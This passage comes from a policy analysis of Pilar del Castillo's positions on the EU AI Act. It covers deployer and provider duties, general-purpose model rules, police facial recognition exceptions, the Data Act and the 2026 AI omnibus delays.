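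The drafting does not suit users well, though. Del Castillo left unchanged the Commission's list of 13 things that a quality management system must contain. The list includes procedures for designing and developing the AI, but an employer that buys a finished tool does neither. The employer usually cannot inspect the training data either, so it could not ensure that the data was representative. "Corresponding obligations" may mean that each party would document only its own duties, and "technically feasible" might excuse an employer without access to the data, but the courts would have to decide whether those readings are right. The duties are also hard to reconcile with del Castillo's earlier argument that Europe's growth depends on how widely companies adopt AI, because they would have raised costs for the companies adopting it.

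Parliament and the final Act left providers responsible for quality management and training data, but the final Act requires more of deployers in other ways than the Commission proposed. Deployers that control a system's input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties are closer to what Kountoura and the Social Democrats had asked for than to amendment 476.

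### Who becomes the provider: a language model that ranks job applicants

Amendment 493 deals with AI that its developer did not build for a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), another company would take over a provider's duties if it marketed a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's purpose, or substantially modified it. All three conditions apply only to systems that are already high-risk, and a general language model is not.

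If a firm licenses such a model, adapts it to rank job applicants and sells the result as its own product, the firm is the provider under the Commission's draft. This is because it has developed a high-risk system and put its name on it, and Amendment 493 would not have changed that.

Now suppose the firm sells nothing. Its personnel department uses the model under the original maker's brand and instructs it to rank the firm's own job applicants. The maker never intended this use, and the firm has not changed a system that was already high-risk, so the Commission's draft does not clearly make anyone the provider. A regulator could argue that the adapted model is a new system, which the firm developed and put into service. This argument is fairly strong if the firm retrained the model on past applications, but weak if it only wrote a page of instructions.

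Amendment 493 would make the firm the provider because it puts an AI system into service for a listed use for which the system was "not originally or specifically developed". Article 25 of the final Act does the same for anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The 2026 omnibus has amended Article 25, but the summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page still includes this rule.

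| Situation | Commission draft | Amendment 493 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sells the ranking tool under its own name | Firm is the provider | Firm is the provider | Firm is the provider |
| Firm adapts the maker's model for its own hiring | Unclear | Firm is the provider | Firm is the provider |
| Maker of the general model | No specific duties | No specific duties | Separate duties for general-purpose models |

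Amendment 493 closed a gap and gave the duties to the party that chose the risky use. Its wording is looser than the final Act's because it refers to "uses or sectors" on the high-risk lists. A firm that uses a language model to write its staff newsletter is arguably using AI in the personnel sector, though few people would call that high-risk. The final Act avoids this problem because its test is whether the system itself has become high-risk.

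The Council of the European Union's presidency compromise text of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), already treated a company that gave a general-purpose system a regulated purpose as that system's provider. So did Maydell's draft, which del Castillo was amending. Maydell had put the rule in a recital, which explains a law but creates no duties, and del Castillo wrote it into a binding article. ITRE's final opinion contains neither version.

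### From one provider to shared duties

Under amendment 493, the firm in the example would have carried the provider's duties alone, including documenting how the system works and answering for data it had probably never seen. Maydell had worried that this burden might "fall solely on SMEs and start-ups", so her draft asked makers for technical help. The Social Democrats went further in amendment 494. They also made the adapting company the provider, but required the maker to disclose the system's limitations and risks and to give the company the transparency and audit access it needed to comply. The rule also covered open-source systems.

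Del Castillo proposed no duties for the makers. That does not prove she opposed such duties, because she was amending a draft under which makers were already expected to help, and ChatGPT was not released until eight months later. But amendment 494 shows that members of the same committee could see the problem at the time.

The other institutions then moved towards binding duties for makers. In December 2022 the Council proposed to extend many high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. These requirements would apply once the Commission had worked out the details. A maker could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. In June 2023 Parliament instead proposed to regulate "foundation models", large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their makers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their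 data, document the model and register it, whatever its later use. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. A compromise that December gave the final Act two levels of binding duties, with the stricter level for the most powerful models. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the resulting chain into makers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The firm in the example could be a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer at once.

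The practical difference from amendment 493 for that firm is the information it can demand. The firm still has the provider's duties for the ranking system, but the model's maker has to tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. Recital 85 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, gives "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" as the reason for involving the makers of general-purpose systems. However, makers of open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 25, a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its AI system also does not have to hand over documentation to a firm that uses the system for a high-risk purpose anyway.

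## Del Castillo on the AI Act from the final negotiations to 2026

Del Castillo spoke about the AI Act in the full Parliament on 13 June 2023, the day before members voted on their negotiating position. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) prints her short speech in Spanish. She called AI essential for innovation and growth but said its development depends on trust, and argued that AI will never reach its full potential if people distrust it.

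Most of her amendments were meant to keep duties feasible and limited, but in the speech she presented rules as a way to help AI spread. A borrower who can find out that an algorithm refused her loan, and can challenge the refusal, has less reason to object to banks using algorithms at all.

She said the law should guarantee the right to know when a high-risk system makes a decision and the right to seek collective redress. Collective redress lets people with the same complaint bring one claim together, which matters when a faulty system does a little harm to each of several thousand people. Benifei, opening the debate, listed collective action among the protections that Parliament had added to the Commission's proposal. None of del Castillo's seven amendments a year earlier had dealt with remedies, so she was endorsing protections she had not asked for then, though it is easy for a member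 to praise a compromise on the eve of a vote. The final Act contains versions of both rights. Deployers must tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions.

### Police use of AI

The rest of the speech was about security. Del Castillo wanted the law to give authorities effective tools to prevent terrorist attacks, find missing people and act whenever children's lives are at stake. She said that all these uses must have judicial authorisation and a time limit.

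Facial recognition, which she did not mention, was the main dispute of the day. The lead committees wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public places, where cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people. The EPP wanted exceptions, and Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that this position divided the group from the Social Democrats, liberals, Greens and Left. Del Castillo's examples match the exceptions that her colleagues were defending, so she probably supported some exceptions, though it is less clear how many. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, mentioned only missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, added suspects in any crime punishable by at least three years in prison, which del Castillo did not.

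Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, made the best case for exceptions. He told Parliament that of the abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours. Benifei replied that the committees' text already let police search recorded footage after a crime, under a judge's control. Such searches help to solve a kidnapping but may come too late to stop it.

The safeguards that del Castillo asked for answer only some of the objections to letting police scan passers-by for suspects. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens group, pointed out that courts are always looking for thousands of people, so police could always find a reason to keep the cameras running. A time limit helps only if judges are willing to let it expire. Even if a judge's order names one suspect, the system has to scan everyone who walks past.

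Parliament kept the ban in its negotiating position, but the final Act allows real-time identification in narrow cases, including searches for missing people and the prevention of terrorist attacks. Police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The result is close to what del Castillo wanted, but it would probably have been the same without her speech, because the Commission had proposed exceptions in 2021 and the national governments insisted on them in the negotiations.

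### Statements around the final deal

On 5 December 2023, four days before the political agreement on the Act, del Castillo hosted a Forum discussion on AI and the future of democracy. Her guests were Tudorache and Ajit Jaokar, an Oxford academic who wrote the Forum's report on the digital world towards 2040. According to the European Internet Forum, she spoke about how deeply technology is changing society and politics, and said the 2024 European election was a good moment to think carefully about it. Tudorache called for a new social contract, universal access to AI and similar rules worldwide.

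The Forum's summary includes no view from del Castillo on the points still in dispute that week, such as biometric identification and the rules for general-purpose models. She was there to introduce the speakers, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thought about those points.

She was more positive about regulation on 20 February 2024, when she hosted Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, for a review of the parliamentary term. According to the European Internet Forum's summary, she counted progress on AI among the term's achievements, alongside data governance rules and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She presented them as steps towards a stronger digital single market and greater digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. She also said they encouraged innovation within a framework that puts safety, privacy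 and ethics first. The wording is the Forum's, and del Castillo had reason to speak well of the term because she had led Parliament's work on one of its main data laws. Still, the summary contains no warning that the rules had gone too far, although the review was an obvious occasion for one.

Del Castillo neither spoke in the final plenary debate on 12 March 2024 nor submitted a written statement, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). The chair gave the floor to only five of the members who asked for it at the end, and Seán Kelly, an Irish EPP member, protested on behalf of the others.

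The next day Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported. Neither these totals nor those of June 2023 show how del Castillo voted. Clune welcomed the Act on behalf of the EPP, but that does not establish how each EPP member voted.

### The Data Act and the other digital laws

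Del Castillo did negotiate the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Manufacturers of machine tools have usually controlled the data that sensors record about how the machines run, even after selling them. Under the Data Act, a factory that owns such a machine can obtain this data and can tell the manufacturer to share it with another company, such as a start-up that predicts breakdowns.

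AI developers need such data because a model learns from examples. To predict breakdowns, the start-up needs records from many machines, including some that failed, and any single factory has few of those. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, said "no data, no AI" in the March 2024 debate and named computing power and algorithms as the other two ingredients.

Del Castillo wrote about the Data Act in "Three Pillars for Europe's Tech Competitiveness", a January 2025 essay in The European Files' magazine issue *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe’s potential*. She expected the law to open up "an almost infinite amount of industrial data" while respecting trade secrets and intellectual property, and thought small firms and start-ups would benefit most.

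That is optimistic, because the start-up has no right of its own to the readings and has to persuade each factory to ask for them. Collecting data from 500 machines could require dozens of separate agreements. The start-up may not use the data to build a competing machine, and the manufacturer can demand protection for its trade secrets or, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data. The Data Act is also little help in training large language models, which learn mainly from text. It helps industrial AI most, which fits del Castillo's view since 2018 that the gains from AI lie in existing sectors.

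The Data Act and the AI Act can apply to the same product, along with several other laws. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to detect irregular heartbeats, using readings from monitors that patients wear at home. The Data Act lets the patients have their readings sent to the company. The GDPR also applies, because these are health data about identifiable people, and it limits the company to collecting the data it needs. The AI Act may require the company to collect more, since the training data for a high-risk system must be sufficiently representative, which means including readings from patients of different ages and backgrounds. Medical device law governs the safety of the finished product. None of these requirements is unreasonable, but a small company has to meet all of them at once.

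In these statements, del Castillo said little about how to make the laws fit together. In February 2024 she praised several of them as a group. In the essay she called for a digital single market with less bureaucracy, more standardisation and more interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). She did not name any conflicting provisions or say which should take precedence. Her most specific proposal on overlap is still her 2020 proposal to rely on each sector's existing regulators.

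Other EPP members were more specific. In June 2023 Voss asked the negotiators to remove overlaps and contradictions between the AI Act and other digital and sectoral laws. In March 2024 he said that developers needed good training data, including personal data, and that this would require adjustments involving the GDPR. Schwab was concerned about double regulation in medical technology. Del Castillo had signed amendments led by Voss in 2021, but that does not show that she agreed with him on these points. Breton told Parliament that the new AI Office, the Commission body that helps to enforce the Act, would clarify how the Act interacts with other laws. Two years later the problem remained. Arnal (2026), in *La propuesta de la Comisión Europea para la simplificación de la normativa*, described the EU's digital rules as the most ambitious and complex in the world, and called the Commission's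 simplification plans a first correction rather than an end point.

### Competitiveness and the dispute over innovation

By late 2024, EU politicians were talking less about new digital laws and more about economic growth, mainly because of a September report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, on why the EU economy was falling behind. Del Castillo spoke in Parliament's debates on the future of European competitiveness on 17 September and on the skills gap on 24 October. Parltrack's *2 Plenary speeches of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA* records only the dates and titles, but she covered both subjects in the January 2025 essay.

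In the essay, del Castillo attributes the EU's competitiveness gap with regions such as the United States largely to a lack of innovation in the tech sector. Her three pillars are more digital innovation, better digital infrastructure and better digital skills. She gives the most detail on infrastructure, citing a shortfall of at least €200 billion for 5G and 6G networks. She wants the EU to invest in edge computing, which processes data near its source instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. She also wants more supercomputers, with access for small firms and start-ups, and less dependence on imported chips.

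Regulation is not one of the essay's pillars. She calls for cutting red tape only in the conclusion, without naming a law, and she does not mention the AI Act. If networks, computing power and skills are what hold Europe back, the Act can be only a small part of the problem. The essay is therefore poor evidence that she is a critic of the Act, but it does not defend the Act either.

Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was more critical in the same issue. He welcomed the Act as a sign that Europe was shaping technology, but warned that overregulation puts European companies at a disadvantage and "drives innovation abroad". Del Castillo and her co-signatories had made a similar claim in 2020 about unclear and fragmented rules, but she did not repeat it in 2025.

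In his essay in that issue, Benifei responds directly to the claim that the AI Act obstructs innovation. He thinks the claim is popular because people look at the two or three companies that did very well without regulation and overlook the accidents, violations of users' rights and lawsuits. He mentions badly designed algorithms that harmed people in Europe who were applying for state support or receiving grades.

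Benifei makes three arguments for the Act. He expects it to create trust in AI, just as people buy household appliances without worrying because the CE mark shows that they meet EU safety rules. A start-up in the EU also faces one law, whereas in the United States it may have to follow a different one in each state. And small firms get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can experiment without risking penalties. He admits that compliance takes effort and that start-ups will need investment and support.

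Del Castillo made the same argument about trust in June 2023, and the argument about a single law is close to her old complaint about fragmentation. She and Benifei differ mainly in emphasis. Benifei wants companies to design for compliance from the start, while del Castillo wants Europe to build the networks, computers and skills it lacks, but a government could do both.

Neither of them measures the effect of the Act on innovation, and in January 2025 nobody could have done so, because none of its rules had yet begun to apply. Benifei's comparison with the CE mark also has a practical problem. A manufacturer of kettles can look up the technical standards it has to meet, but the standards for high-risk AI were unfinished. A company that took his advice had to guess what some of the requirements would mean in practice, and guessing wrong is expensive for a small firm. (Stéphanie Yon-Courtin,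 a French liberal, blamed something else again in the same issue: a few large companies control the data and cloud services that AI developers need. The Data Act bars the largest platforms from receiving product data at a user's request, so del Castillo's own law does a little about this.)

### What the AI omnibus changed

The missing standards were the main reason for the AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It is part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. The Commission had published ten such packages by June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Parliament adopted the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. More than a quarter of those taking part abstained, compared with 8% in the final vote on the AI Act.

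The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ECIJA, *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
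| At least one national sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The provider of a hiring tool therefore gets another 16 months, but the tool is still high-risk and the provider still has to check its data for bias. The delay spares companies from following rules whose technical details do not yet exist. Job applicants also wait longer for the Act's protection, although equality and data protection law already apply to them.

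Other changes are permanent. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a narrower definition of a safety component, one factor that can make AI in a product high-risk. AI that shortens the wait for a lift would no longer automatically count as a safety component if its failure endangers nobody, but AI that controls the brakes still would. AI in machinery has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, which must protect people equally well. Some relief for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones, and registering a system takes less paperwork.

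The omnibus does more than deregulate. Besides the new bans, it makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. It also lets companies process personal data, when strictly necessary and under safeguards, to find and correct harmful bias, even in systems that are not high-risk.

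The change for machinery resembles the reliance on sector regulators that del Castillo and her colleagues wanted in 2020, but the resemblance is not evidence that she shaped or supported the omnibus. Her essay came out ten months before the Commission proposed it, and the vote totals do not show how she voted.

The omnibus also does little about the overlap between digital laws. It amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on civil aviation and machinery, but not the Data Act or the GDPR (ECIJA, 2026). The company with the heart monitors has an extra year to prepare for the AI Act and more freedom to use patients' data to check for bias, but it still has to satisfy the same four laws.
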